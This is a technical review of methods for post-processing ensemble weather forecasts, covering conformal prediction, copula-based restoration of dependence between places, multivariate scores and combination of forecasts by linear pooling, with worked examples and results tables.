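An embedding doesn't help at a new station, because there are no past observations to fit it to. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026) tested several methods for this situation by withholding 30% of German stations from training, then scoring 48-hour forecasts at both the training and the withheld stations. The methods included a simple network, a graph network that passes information between stations within 50 km of each other, and a transformer that passes information between all stations and fits the strength of each connection. The table shows the CRPS in °C for temperature forecasts made with 41 predictors.

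| Method | Stations with training data | Withheld stations |
|---|---|---|
| Local EMOS with boosting | 0.782 | 1.066 |
| Simple network | 0.790 | 0.874 |
| Graph network | 0.769 | 0.945 |
| Transformer | 0.760 | 0.869 |

Local EMOS did badly at withheld stations because it had to use the coefficients of the most similar training station. The graph network also lost much of its skill there. It ignored height when linking stations, and it did especially badly on the Feldberg, a Black Forest summit station at 1,490 m. At Erfurt-Weimar, which had two training stations nearby, the graph network's mean absolute error was 17% lower than the simple network's.

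The ranking of the methods depended on the predictors and the weather variable. When the only predictors were the mean and standard deviation of the temperature ensemble, local EMOS had a CRPS 15% lower than the simple network's at stations with training data. For wind speed at withheld stations, boosted EMOS fitted to groups of similar stations was the best method with all predictors, and it beat the simple network on 86% of days.

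The networks' prediction intervals were also too narrow at withheld stations. Their nominal 96.1% temperature intervals contained 92.7% of observations for the simple network, 92.1% for the transformer and 88.8% for the graph network. A boosted EMOS with the same coefficients everywhere reached 97.3%, but its intervals were at least about 30% wider. The networks had fitted their interval widths to errors at the training stations, and errors at new stations are larger. The forecasts date from 2007–2016, so the gains may differ in size for today's ensembles.

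### Uncertainty about the network itself

Two fits of the same network to the same data give different forecasts, because training starts from random weights. Rasp and Lerch therefore fitted each network ten times and averaged the predicted means and standard deviations. This slightly improved the forecasts of the more complex networks.

Averaging parameters reduces noise in the fit, but it does not represent the disagreement between fits. Suppose two networks predict normal distributions with means of 18 °C and 22 °C, each with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Averaging their parameters gives a mean of 20 °C and the same standard deviation. Averaging the two distributions gives a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, or a standard deviation of 2.8 °C.

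Averaging the networks' probabilities widens the forecast by adding their disagreement to its spread. This can count the same uncertainty twice, because each network's standard deviation already reflects the errors of networks like it. For this reason the wind gust study averaged quantiles instead, which for normal distributions is the same as averaging their means and standard deviations. The wider forecast is easier to justify in unusual weather, when the networks may disagree far more than they did in training.

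A Bayesian network puts a prior on the weights and averages the forecast distributions over the posterior. An exact calculation is impractical. A network with 44 inputs, 50 hidden nodes and two outputs has 2,352 weights and constants, and their covariance matrix would have about 2.8 million distinct entries. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent normal for each weight, and fits it as closely as possible to the posterior. Dropout switches off random nodes during fitting. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on when forecasting, and averaging many runs, also approximates a Bayesian average.

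Both approximations can misjudge the uncertainty. Treating the weights as independent ignores how one weight can compensate for another, and the spread from dropout depends on how many nodes the forecaster chooses to switch off. Both methods also cover only uncertainty about the weights, so the network still has to output a standard deviation for the weather. With 1.6 million training cases, as in the German temperature study, uncertainty about the weights should usually be small compared with uncertainty about the weather. It matters more with a short archive or with predictors unlike any in the training data.

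### Narrowing the forecasts with a penalty

Post-processing usually widens the forecast. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* tried to limit this by adding a penalty to the training score:

CRPS + 0.006 × width of the central 96.2% interval

The study trained five network set-ups, with and without the penalty, on temperature forecasts for 2017 and tested them on forecasts for 2018. The set-ups differed in architecture and in whether they pooled stations and lead times.

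| Set-up | Width (°C) | Coverage | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small global network | 6.98 → 6.11 | 93.6% → 91.4% | 1.020 → 0.993 |
| Larger global network | 6.61 → 5.96 | 94.4% → 92.2% | 0.949 → 0.943 |
| One network per lead time | 6.63 → 6.09 | 94.1% → 92.2% | 0.965 → 0.964 |
| 40-day rolling window | 7.87 → 7.08 | 96.2% → 94.5% | 1.009 → 1.004 |
| One network per station | 6.56 → 6.00 | 93.6% → 91.7% | 0.957 → 0.956 |

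The intervals became 8–12% narrower and the CRPS did not get worse. But coverage fell in all five set-ups, and in four of them it was already too low.

A short calculation suggests that most of the narrowing is a direct effect of the penalty. For a normal distribution, the interval is 4.14 standard deviations wide. If the errors are normal and the mean forecasts stay the same, the penalized score is best when the forecast's standard deviation is 92% of the correct one, so the penalty makes the score improper. The interval is then 8% narrower and its coverage falls from 96.2% to 94.2%, but the CRPS rises by only 0.2% because it is nearly flat around its minimum.

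The small improvements in CRPS may have arisen because the unpenalized models were not fully fitted. In four of the set-ups, the penalty also lowered the CRPS on the training data, so the unpenalized fits there must have stopped before reaching the lowest possible CRPS. The penalty may have helped the algorithm find better means, as the study proposes, but a longer or better-tuned fit might have done the same without the loss of coverage.

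### Training with a fair score

The choice of score can also distort the spread in the other direction. As described earlier, Roberts found that training with the fair CRPS can make a correction too wide if it lets members depend on one another. A linear example shows why. The correction of each member is

x̂ₖ = a + b x̄ + c(xₖ − x̄)

where x̄ is the ensemble mean. Suppose the ensemble is already perfect, with members and observation each equal to a shared signal plus independent noise, all with variance 1. The correction should then leave the members alone, with a = 0 and b = c = 1. The table shows the values that minimize each score instead.

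| Members in training | b | c, standard CRPS | c, fair CRPS | Spread divided by error, fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 2.37 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The fair CRPS penalizes the members' distance from the observation and rewards their distance from each other. If the K members were independent draws, stretching their noise by a factor c would add c² to the variance of the distance from the observation. Here the stretched deviations sum to zero, so they add only c²(K − 1)/K. The reward is as large as for independent draws but the penalty is smaller, so the c that gives the best score is too large.

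The standard CRPS keeps the spread equal to the error, but the corrected members vary too little from day to day because b is below 1. With ten members, their long-run variance is only 90% of the observed variance.

Roberts's network for weekly temperatures, in which ensemble members exchange information, was also sensitive to ensemble size. Training it with three members instead of nine raised the spread from 1.2 to 2.8 times the error.

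Roberts's solution, the trajectory transformer, corrects each member separately and combines information across that member's six weekly forecasts rather than across members. The corrected members stay independent, so the fair CRPS remains fair. Training with three members gave almost the same results as training with nine.

The network cannot use the spread of the ensemble it is correcting. Nearly all of its benefit came from removing average errors. When Roberts removed these errors from the raw forecasts too, those forecasts were slightly better than the network's for the first week. Roberts presents the method as a proof of concept and not as ready for operational use.

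### Conformal prediction with a fixed set of past errors

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction guarantees its coverage, provided that the past and new forecast errors are exchangeable. To build a 90% interval for tomorrow's temperature, a forecaster takes 99 past forecasts not used to fit the correction and gives each an error score, such as the absolute error. The interval extends from tomorrow's forecast by the 90th smallest score in each direction. If that score is 2.5 °C and the forecast is 20 °C, the interval runs from 17.5 to 22.5 °C.

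The guarantee follows from the same argument as the flat rank histogram. If tomorrow's score is exchangeable with the 99 past ones and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take each rank from 1 to 100. Tomorrow's observation falls within the interval if the score's rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. This holds for any distribution of errors and any quality of forecast, although a bad forecast gives wide intervals.

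With an ensemble, the score can measure how far the observation falls outside a range between two ensemble percentiles. Suppose the 5th and 95th percentiles are 18 and 22 °C. An observation of 23 °C scores 1 °C, and one of 21 °C scores −1 °C because it is 1 °C inside the nearer end of the range. If the 90th smallest past score is 1.5 °C, the range is extended by that amount at both ends, giving an interval of 16.5 to 23.5 °C. A negative score would narrow the range instead. The interval's width still changes with the ensemble's spread.

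Weather forecasts violate the exchangeability assumption because their errors change with the season, with model upgrades and with the climate, which also makes old training data misleading. Errors also persist from day to day, so yesterday's score is more like today's than a score from two months ago is, and the order of the scores matters.

### Adapting the interval as errors arrive

Online conformal prediction gives up exchangeability and corrects the interval after each outcome. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* describes a version for forecasts made τ days ahead. It adds a padding c to each end of the ensemble's interval and updates it by

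new c = previous c + η(miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the latest observation fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, α is the intended miss rate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. For a 90% interval with η = 0.5 °C, a miss adds 0.45 °C to the padding and a hit removes 0.05 °C. One miss offsets nine hits, so the padding stays level only when 10% of forecasts miss.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Over T forecasts, the total change in c equals ηT times the difference between the actual miss rate and α. The padding cannot grow without limit, because once it is large enough every observation is a hit and it shrinks again. If all temperatures and forecasts lie within a range of b degrees, then

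|miss rate − α| ≤ (b + τη)/(ηT)

This holds for any sequence of weather, with no assumption about probability, but the bound can be loose. With a range of 60 °C, η = 0.5 °C and five-day forecasts, the miss rate can still be up to 12.5 percentage points from its target after 1,000 forecasts.

The study applied the method to GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with machine learning. It tested global five-day forecasts of temperature and 12-hour precipitation from 2022 to 2024. It adjusted the level of the quantile taken from the past year's scores, rather than the padding itself, so that one step size worked in every climate. After a few days, coverage was within one percentage point of the target. This must be an average over many places, since the coverage of ten forecasts at one place can only be a multiple of 10%.

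Most of the raw intervals were too narrow, and conformal prediction brought average coverage almost exactly to the target at every level tested. The CRPS hardly changed. EMOS improved coverage by less, but the study fitted it to only the latest 30 days at each grid point. If these are calendar days, they contain about ten NeuralGCM forecasts and eight or nine from AIFS ENS, which is very few for estimating four coefficients. The comparison therefore shows that conformal prediction works with little tuning, but not that it beats a well-trained EMOS.

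### Average coverage and coverage on a given day

Conformal methods guarantee coverage on average over time. If three-quarters of days are calm and a quarter are stormy, intervals that contain every observation on calm days and 60% on stormy ones have the intended 90% coverage overall, but their coverage is too low on stormy days, when people need them most. Even a forecaster who alternates between extremely wide and extremely narrow intervals can meet the guarantee. As with any other method, coverage should therefore be checked within groups of days, such as those with a large ensemble spread.

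The study also measured coverage on days when the observed value exceeded the 95th percentile of climatology. The raw ensembles had worse coverage on these days. Conformal prediction improved coverage for extreme temperatures but didn't fully correct it, and helped only slightly for extreme precipitation.

Part of this shortfall comes from selecting days by their outcome. On days when the outcome exceeds its 95th percentile, even the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals in the earlier simulation contain only about 60% of outcomes, because these days disproportionately include ones when the weather exceeded a good forecast. Low coverage on extreme days therefore does not prove that a forecast is miscalibrated. A fairer check selects days when the forecast gave a high probability of an extreme, which can be identified beforehand.

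The method also adds the same padding to both ends, so it widens a biased interval instead of moving it. Separate paddings for the two ends would help. The method runs separately for each place, lead time and coverage level, and gives intervals rather than a joint forecast for several places.

### Data needs and weather beyond the record

EMOS is hard to beat for one weather variable and a short record. In the German temperature study, a forest was worse than local EMOS with one year of data but 10% better with nine. The full network beat both with only one year, because it pooled about 180,000 cases from all stations. When extra predictors are available, a network is therefore a good choice if many stations can share it, and a forest or boosted EMOS is a good choice if a single station has a long record. Quantile regression is worth its additional parameters when no standard family of distributions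 fits the errors.

Lakatos trained most of the networks on 3,283 days of data, compared with 30 to 450 days for EMOS without extra predictors. Consistent data over the longer period usually requires reforecasts. Conformal prediction needs far less data than the networks, but it cannot make a poor forecast sharp.

The methods differ most when the weather goes beyond anything in the archive.

| Method | What limits or determines the upper tail |
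|---|---|
| EMOS, or a network that outputs distribution parameters | the chosen family |
| Quantile regression | the highest fitted quantile |
| Forest or isotonic regression | the highest observation in training |
| Network that outputs a histogram | the upper edge of the last bin |
| Network that outputs a Bernstein quantile function | its largest coefficient |
| Conformal prediction with fixed scores | the largest past score |

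A forest gives no probability to temperatures above the highest in its training data, but stations in a large network regularly record them. Without any trend, the chance that a station's highest temperature next year exceeds those of the past nine years is one in ten. In a network of 500 stations, about 50 would break their nine-year record each year, and a forest fitted only to a station's own data from those nine years would have given the new record no probability. Warming makes such heat records more common. As a remedy, Vannitsem and colleagues describe fitting a parametric distribution to the past days that the forest selects, so that the tail of the forecast extends beyond the values observed on those days.

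A parametric tail assigns a probability to unprecedented values, but few data support that probability. Few data support a high quantile either, since one year of data at a station has only three or four days above the 99th percentile. When a network's predictors are outside their past range, it also extrapolates linearly from the few training cases near the edge of that range, and the archive has no data to confirm the slope.

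In the wind gust study, the raw ensemble was no better than climatology for gusts above 25 m/s. All the correction methods still had skill at the highest thresholds tested, but their skill declined above 30 m/s, most of all for the forest and boosted EMOS. Both were fitted to each station separately, so they had few strong gusts to learn from, while the networks learned from storms at all 175 stations.

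## Restoring dependence between places, times and variables

The corrections described so far mostly give a separate distribution for each place, hour and weather variable, but many risks depend on several of them at once. Suppose a town floods only when both of its rivers rise above their 90th percentile, and each river has a 10% chance of doing so tomorrow. The chance of a flood is 1% if the rivers are independent and 10% if they always rise together, and even perfect forecasts for each river separately can't be used to determine which is right.

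Totals have the same problem. If N forecast errors each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, then

variance of the total error = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the forecast error at each of 100 wind farms has a standard deviation of 10 MW, the total error has a standard deviation of 100 MW when the errors are independent, but 554 MW when every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) describes a power shortage as a joint event, in which low wind, low sun and high demand coincide. Treating supply and demand as independent therefore ignores the dependence that determines the risk.

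### Sklar's theorem

Sklar's theorem, from 1959, divides any joint distribution into two parts. The first is the set of distributions for the individual quantities. The second is a copula, which describes how high or low values of one quantity go with high or low values of the others. In symbols, the joint distribution function is

H(y₁, ..., y_D) = C(F₁(y₁), ..., F_D(y_D))

where F₁, ..., F_D are the individual distribution functions and the copula C is a joint distribution function for D quantities that are each uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem also works in reverse, because joining any copula to any individual distributions gives a valid joint distribution. A forecaster can therefore correct each quantity with EMOS, BMA or a neural network and choose the copula afterwards.

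In the flood example, both distribution functions equal 0.9 at the threshold, so the chance that both rivers exceed it is C(0.9, 0.9) − 0.8. Independence gives C = 0.81 and a 1% chance of a flood, while complete dependence gives C = 0.9 and a 10% chance.

### Ensemble copula coupling

The simplest way to choose a copula is to take it from the raw ensemble. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, gave a common framework to several methods that do this:

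1. Correct the forecast for each place, time and variable separately.
2. From each corrected distribution, take as many values as the ensemble has members. With K members, the usual choice is the quantiles at levels 1/(K + 1), 2/(K + 1), ..., K/(K + 1).
3. Rank the raw members separately for each place, time and variable.
4. Give each member the corrected value with the same rank as its raw value.

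Suppose three members forecast the flow of two rivers, one at site A and the other at site B. The corrected quantiles are 11, 13 and 16 cubic metres per second at A and 6, 8 and 11 at B.

| Member | Raw A | Rank | Corrected A | Raw B | Rank | Corrected B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The corrected members are (13, 16, 11) at A and (6, 11, 8) at B. If a flood occurs when the total flow exceeds 25, only the second member predicts one, so the chance is one in three. If each site kept the same distribution but the two were independent, all nine pairs of quantiles would be equally likely and only 16 + 11 would exceed 25, so the chance would be one in nine.

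The method needs almost no computation beyond sorting, which matters because weather forecasts are so large. In an example from Schefzik and colleagues, a forecast of five variables on a grid of 500 by 500 cells, at ten heights and 72 lead times, contains 900 million quantities. A correction that only shifts and stretches the members at each place keeps their order, so it doesn't need the reordering step.

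Rain is harder because the dry members all forecast zero, so forecasters have to break the ties between them at random. If the correction gives some of these members light rain, that rain goes to randomly chosen members at each station, and the scenarios can contain scattered showers that no weather model produced.

### The Schaake shuffle

The Schaake shuffle, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2004, takes its rank order from past observations instead. For three scenarios, the forecaster picks three past dates. If the flows on those dates were 5, 9 and 14 at A and 4, 10 and 6 at B, their ranks are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2). Reordering the corrected quantiles to match these ranks gives (11, 13, 16) at A and (6, 11, 8) at B. The totals are 17, 24 and 24, so no scenario now includes a flood.

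The observations contain real local relationships that a coarse model may miss, and a long record can supply more scenarios than the ensemble has members. But choosing dates at random ignores today's weather. The similarity-based version picks dates whose ensemble forecasts had a mean and variance like today's. The minimum-divergence version picks dates whose observations fit today's corrected distributions.

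A more basic difficulty is that observations show how weather variables vary together, while a forecast needs to represent how its errors vary together. Temperatures in Berlin and Hamburg both rise in spring, but a good forecast already predicts that. Schefzik and colleagues found negligible correlation between the errors of two-day temperature forecasts at Berlin, Hamburg and Frankfurt. Taking the rank order from observations throughout the year would make the forecasts for these cities far too dependent.

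### Gaussian copulas and spatial models

A parametric copula replaces the list of ranks with a formula. The Gaussian copula needs only a correlation matrix. The forecaster finds the PIT of each past observation under its corrected forecast, converts the PIT to the standard normal value at the same percentile, and computes the correlations between places. To make a scenario, the forecaster draws normal values with these correlations and converts each to the same percentile of today's corrected distribution for that place. These correlations describe dependence between forecast errors rather than between observations, because they are computed from PIT values.

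The correlation matrix becomes hard to estimate as the number of places grows, because it has 190 different correlations for 20 stations and 744,810 for a grid of 1,221 cells. Spatial Gaussian models need fewer parameters because they make correlation a function of distance, such as e^(−h/r) for two places a distance h apart, where r is the only parameter. They can also produce scenarios for places without stations. Markovian EMOS uses similar random fields for the coefficients of the correction, rather than for the errors that remain. Horizontal distance alone can be misleading in mountains, as in the wind gust model.

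The Gaussian copula also makes joint extremes too rare if the real dependence persists in the tails. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.7, when one river exceeds its 90th percentile, the other exceeds its own 47% of the time. This falls to 27% at the 99th percentile and 16% at the 99.9th. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* rejects the Gaussian copula for this reason and recommends simulating demand, wind and solar power together from the weather record.

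Vine copulas, which build a joint distribution from copulas for pairs of quantities, are more flexible. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026) describes versions in which the strength of each pair's dependence varies with time or place. Another method, *COBASE* (2025), draws scenarios from a parametric copula and uses only their rank order to arrange evenly spaced quantiles of the corrected distributions. This avoids the sampling noise that random draws add at each place.

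### Energy and variogram scores

Comparing these methods requires a score for joint forecasts, because the CRPS at each place ignores the order of the members. The energy score extends the CRPS by replacing the absolute difference with the distance between two lists of values:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the list of observations, X and X′ are independent scenarios from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Variables in different units need rescaling first.

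The energy score is strictly proper, but errors in dependence affect it only weakly. Suppose the temperatures at two stations are normal with a standard deviation of 1 °C and a correlation of 0.8. A forecast that has the correct distribution at each station but treats the stations as independent has an expected energy score of 0.868, only 3% worse than the perfect forecast's 0.843. A forecast with the correct correlation but half the correct standard deviation at each station scores 8% worse than the perfect forecast.

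The variogram score compares the differences between places:

variogram score = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The weights wᵢⱼ are often all 1, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. With p = 1, the forecast that treats the two stations as independent has an expected score 3.7 times that of the perfect forecast.

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so it misses other errors. Adding 10 °C to the forecast at every station does not change the differences between stations, so the score stays the same. Errors in spread and correlation can also cancel. In the example, a forecast with standard deviations of 0.63 °C and a correlation of 0.5 gets the same score as the perfect forecast. It is therefore best to use the two scores together.

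Schefzik and colleagues used the energy score to test two-day forecasts for Berlin, Hamburg and Frankfurt over a year. For pressure, the raw ensemble scored 1.478 hPa. Correcting each city separately lowered the score to 1.473, and reordering then lowered it to 1.428, so nearly all the improvement came from restoring the dependence. For temperature, separate correction lowered the score from 2.342 to 1.929 °C, and reordering then lowered it only to 1.927, because the errors in the three cities were almost independent.

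Correcting forecasts separately can make a joint forecast worse by some measures. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, corrected two-day wind forecasts for 129 German stations with EMOS. The CRPS fell by 13% and the energy score by 4%, but the variogram score was worse than the raw ensemble's. Temperature forecasts for 69 stations showed the same pattern.

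### Networks that produce whole scenarios

Methods that reorder values cannot easily use extra predictors, such as cloud or pressure, to decide how strongly places depend on each other today. A generative network can, because it produces the corrected values for all places together. Chen, Janke and colleagues (2022), in *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, built one that works as follows:

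1. A linear formula turns the ensemble means of all predictors into a central forecast for every station.
2. The network draws ten random numbers and scales them by amounts that depend on the ensemble's spread.
3. A second part of the network combines these numbers with the predictors to give a departure from the central forecast at every station.
4. Adding the departures to the central forecasts gives one scenario. New random numbers give another.

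The same ten numbers influence the departures at every station, so the departures can vary together. Training adjusts the network to lower the energy score of 50 scenarios.

Chen and colleagues tested the network on two-day forecasts for Germany in 2016, after training it on data from 2007–2014. They repeated the test on 100 groups of neighbouring stations. The table shows average scores for groups of ten. In the middle rows, "network" means Rasp and Lerch's network that outputs one distribution per station.

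| Method | Temperature, energy | Temperature, variogram | Wind, energy | Wind, variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 4.22 | 39.0 | 3.67 | 39.7 |
| EMOS, raw rank order | 3.37 | 22.6 | 2.55 | 20.2 |
| EMOS, Gaussian copula | 3.37 | 21.0 | 2.53 | 19.0 |
| Network, raw rank order | 2.91 | 19.5 | 2.31 | 18.0 |
| Network, Gaussian copula | 2.90 | 18.0 | 2.30 | 16.9 |
| Generative network | 2.91 | 16.9 | 2.16 | 15.4 |

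For wind, the generative network's energy score was 6% better than that of the best two-step method. Much of this gain probably came from better forecasts at single stations, where its CRPS was 7% lower. The temperature results are clearer evidence that the network modelled dependence better, because the variogram score improved by 6% although the forecasts for single stations were slightly worse. Without the extra predictors, the generative network beat the EMOS methods but not the two-step methods that used the other network.

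Later work has changed the networks' training targets and outputs. Lakatos (2025), in *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing*, trained a network on a weighted sum of the energy and variogram scores, using forecasts of sunlight at 18 stations in northern Chile. Adding the variogram score to the training target also improved the energy score. Lakatos then reordered a simpler network's forecasts to match this network's ranks, which gave a better energy score than using the ranks of the raw ensemble or of past observations. The raw ensemble had only eight members, so its ranks contained little information about the 18 stations. *STIPP* (2026) produces scenarios for stations in the French Alps that are consistent across both neighbouring places and successive hours.

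### Comparisons between the reordering methods

The largest comparison, *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (Lakatos, Lerch and colleagues, 2022), found little difference between the better reordering methods. It used 52-member forecasts for 4,160 temperature stations, 4,388 wind stations and 2,917 rainfall stations around the world. The study first corrected the forecasts for each lead time from one to ten days with EMOS, then joined the ten days at each station into scenarios. The tests covered 2004 to early 2014 for temperature and wind, and 2007 to early 2014 for rain.

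One study tested dual ensemble copula coupling, which adjusts the raw rank order using correlations between past forecast errors, and the two refined versions of the Schaake shuffle. None of the three significantly beat plain ensemble copula coupling with evenly spaced quantiles. For temperature and wind, correcting forecasts separately without reordering them gave a worse variogram score than the raw ensemble.

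The basic Schaake shuffle worked well for wind but badly for temperature, where it did not clearly beat separate correction. Lakatos and colleagues attribute the poor temperature results to mismatched seasons. Typically only 23% of the shuffle's dates came from the same season as the forecast, compared with 43% for the minimum-divergence version. Choosing dates from the same season should remove much of the problem.

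The comparison covered only dependence between days at a single station, so the ranking might differ for dependence between places. For the German stations in the 2026 study, the minimum-divergence shuffle was the best of the older methods. Lakatos compared it with a method that searches for a good rank order instead of copying one. The search starts with the ranks of 50 past observations. It then repeatedly swaps two ranks at a random station and keeps each swap that improves a combination of the energy and variogram scores on past forecasts. After 50,000 attempted swaps, the method uses the resulting order for all later forecasts, though some versions update it slightly each day.

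The orders found by search improved the energy score by 1–2% and the variogram score by about 5–8% over the minimum-divergence shuffle. Without any reordering, the energy score was about 9% worse and the variogram score 27–29% worse. Restoring some reasonable dependence therefore mattered more than the choice between good methods. The new method also had an advantage because it was trained on the scores used to judge it. On rank histograms for joint forecasts, no method was best on every measure.

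### Power from 1,149 solar sites

Grid operators often have forecasts for individual solar plants but need one for the whole fleet. *CoCopula* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with day-ahead forecasts for 1,149 sites in three US power systems, the largest with 751. It estimates the correlations from the first half of a year and tests the fleet forecasts on the second half.

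Treating the sites as independent made the fleet's prediction intervals far too narrow. For example, if 751 sites have equally large, normally distributed errors and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their total error is 8.7 times what it would be if the errors were independent. A nominal 90% interval that assumes independence would then contain the fleet's output only 15% of the time.

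A Gaussian copula widened the intervals, but they still contained too few observations. Moradi and colleagues therefore adjusted the fleet intervals by conformal prediction, giving more weight to past hours similar to the one being forecast. This brought coverage close to the target, and the intervals performed about as well as those from a calibrated forecast made directly for the whole fleet. The adjustment corrects only the fleet's total, so an operator who also needs the combined output of the sites behind one power line would have to calibrate that total separately.

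### When the raw ensemble's dependence is wrong

Ensemble copula coupling copies any error in the raw ensemble's dependence. For example, if two stations take their forecasts from the same grid cell, their raw ranks are identical. The corrected forecasts then always rise and fall together, and the chance that both exceed their 90th percentiles is 10%. If the real dependence is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, the true chance is 3.2%.

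The opposite error occurs when all members share a mistake, such as missing a layer of cloud that cools a whole region. EMOS can widen the distribution at each station to allow for this. But the reordering distributes the added uncertainty according to the differences between members, and those differences don't reflect a mistake that all members share. The forecast of the regional average can then be overconfident even though every station's forecast is calibrated. Schefzik and colleagues recommend comparing the dependence in the ensemble with that in past observations before relying on it.

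The German results suggest that this problem is real. In the table above, the Gaussian copula had a variogram score 6–8% lower than the raw rank order when both used the same distributions at each station. The network forecast wind at individual stations better than EMOS did, but for groups of five stations it scored 4.01 with the raw rank order, no better than the 4.00 of EMOS with a Gaussian copula. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors in the raw ensemble's dependence are a possible reason.

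The alternatives avoid copying the error but have their own weaknesses. Dual ensemble copula coupling can reduce recurring errors, but it starts from the raw ranks, so an unusual error today remains. The basic Schaake shuffle does not use the raw ensemble's dependence, even when the ensemble correctly predicts an unusual pattern. The similarity-based version can select unsuitable dates if the ensemble's mean or spread is misleading. A Gaussian copula fitted to past PIT values includes errors shared by all members, but it represents average dependence over the training period and may not reflect a change in today's weather pattern.

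Chen and colleagues' generative network receives only the mean and standard deviation of each predictor, not the order of the members. This prevents it from copying errors in the members' rank order, but also from using that order when it is correct. It has to learn from past observations how dependence changes with the weather, which requires a long archive and may fail in situations the archive does not contain.

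## Combining ensembles and correcting machine-learned ones

A weather service often has forecasts from several systems, such as its own regional ensemble and ECMWF's two global ones. The simplest way to combine them is to average their predictive distributions. If system i issues the distribution function Fᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the combined forecast is

F(y) = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(y)

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Statisticians call this a linear pool. For a single event such as rain, it is a weighted average of the probabilities. Pooling often improves the score, but if the original forecasts were calibrated, it makes the combined forecast too wide.

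### Why averaging calibrated forecasts spoils calibration

Suppose the outcome is Y = A + B + e, where the three parts are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster observes A and issues N(A, 2). Another observes B and issues N(B, 2). Both are calibrated, because the two parts that each cannot see have a total variance of 2. With equal weights, the pool has mean (A + B)/2 and variance

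2 + (A − B)²/4

The second term comes from the forecasters' disagreement and averages 0.5, so the pool's variance averages 2.5. But the error of the pool's mean is (A + B)/2 + e, which has a variance of only 1.5, so the pool's nominal 90% intervals contain about 96% of outcomes.

The same thing happens with any set of distinct calibrated forecasts, as Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. The pool's PIT is the weighted average of the individual PITs, each of which is uniform with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. An average of different variables with equal variance has a smaller variance than any one of them, so the pool's PIT values cluster near the middle and the histogram has a hump. In the example, their variance is 0.062.

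Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated probabilities for an event cannot be calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of rain by 7/3. Together they raise the probability to 84% (odds of 5.4 to 1), but the average of the two forecasts is only 70%.

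Besides being too wide, the pool gives each forecaster's information half the weight it should have. In the example with A and B, each forecaster has an expected CRPS of 0.80 and the pool has 0.71. Narrowing the pool to the correct variance of 1.5 would lower its CRPS only to 0.69, while a forecaster who saw both A and B would score 0.56. A regression on the two forecast means, like EMOS with separate weights, would give both a weight of 1 and recover the ideal forecast N(A + B, 1). Real weather models share most of their information, so their weights should add up to much less than 2.

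Raw ensembles are usually too narrow, so the extra width from pooling can help. Gneiting and Ranjan think this explains much of the linear pool's success in practice. They also consider the pool a reasonable choice when training data are scarce, because it has few parameters.

### Recalibrating the pool

One repair, the spread-adjusted linear pool, narrows each distribution around its own median by a factor c before averaging. In the example, c = 0.71 reduces each forecaster's variance from 2 to 1 and gives the pool the correct average variance of 1.5.

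The beta-transformed linear pool instead changes the probabilities after averaging:

G(y) = B(Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(y))

Here B is the distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both equal 1, the probabilities stay the same. If both equal 1.5, a 5% chance of falling below some temperature becomes 1.9%, a 20% chance becomes 14%, and 50% stays at 50%, so the forecast gets narrower. Unequal values can also correct a bias. Gneiting and Ranjan fit the weights together with α and β by maximum likelihood. They prove that, for continuous distributions covering the same range, some choice of α and β always gives the PIT the correct variance. This does not guarantee calibration, which requires the whole PIT histogram to be flat.

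They tested both repairs on two-day forecasts of maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport from the eight-member Washington ensemble. They first turned each member's forecast into a normal distribution with its own bias correction, then fitted the pools to 500 days and tested them on the next 559.

| Forecast | Variance of PIT | Typical standard deviation (°C) | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
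| Best single member | 0.069 | 2.00 | 2.041 |
| Linear pool | 0.057 | 2.15 | 2.010 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.070 | 1.79 | 1.961 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.072 | 1.77 | 1.960 |
| BMA | 0.070 | 1.80 | 1.963 |

The linear pool beat every individual member even though it was the most overdispersed forecast, and both corrections improved it further. BMA, itself a linear pool of normal distributions, did as well as the corrected pools because it estimates the standard deviation of those distributions together with the weights. The estimate was 1.57 °C. The members fitted separately had standard deviations of 1.96 to 2.21 °C, which were about right for each member alone but too large for the mixture.

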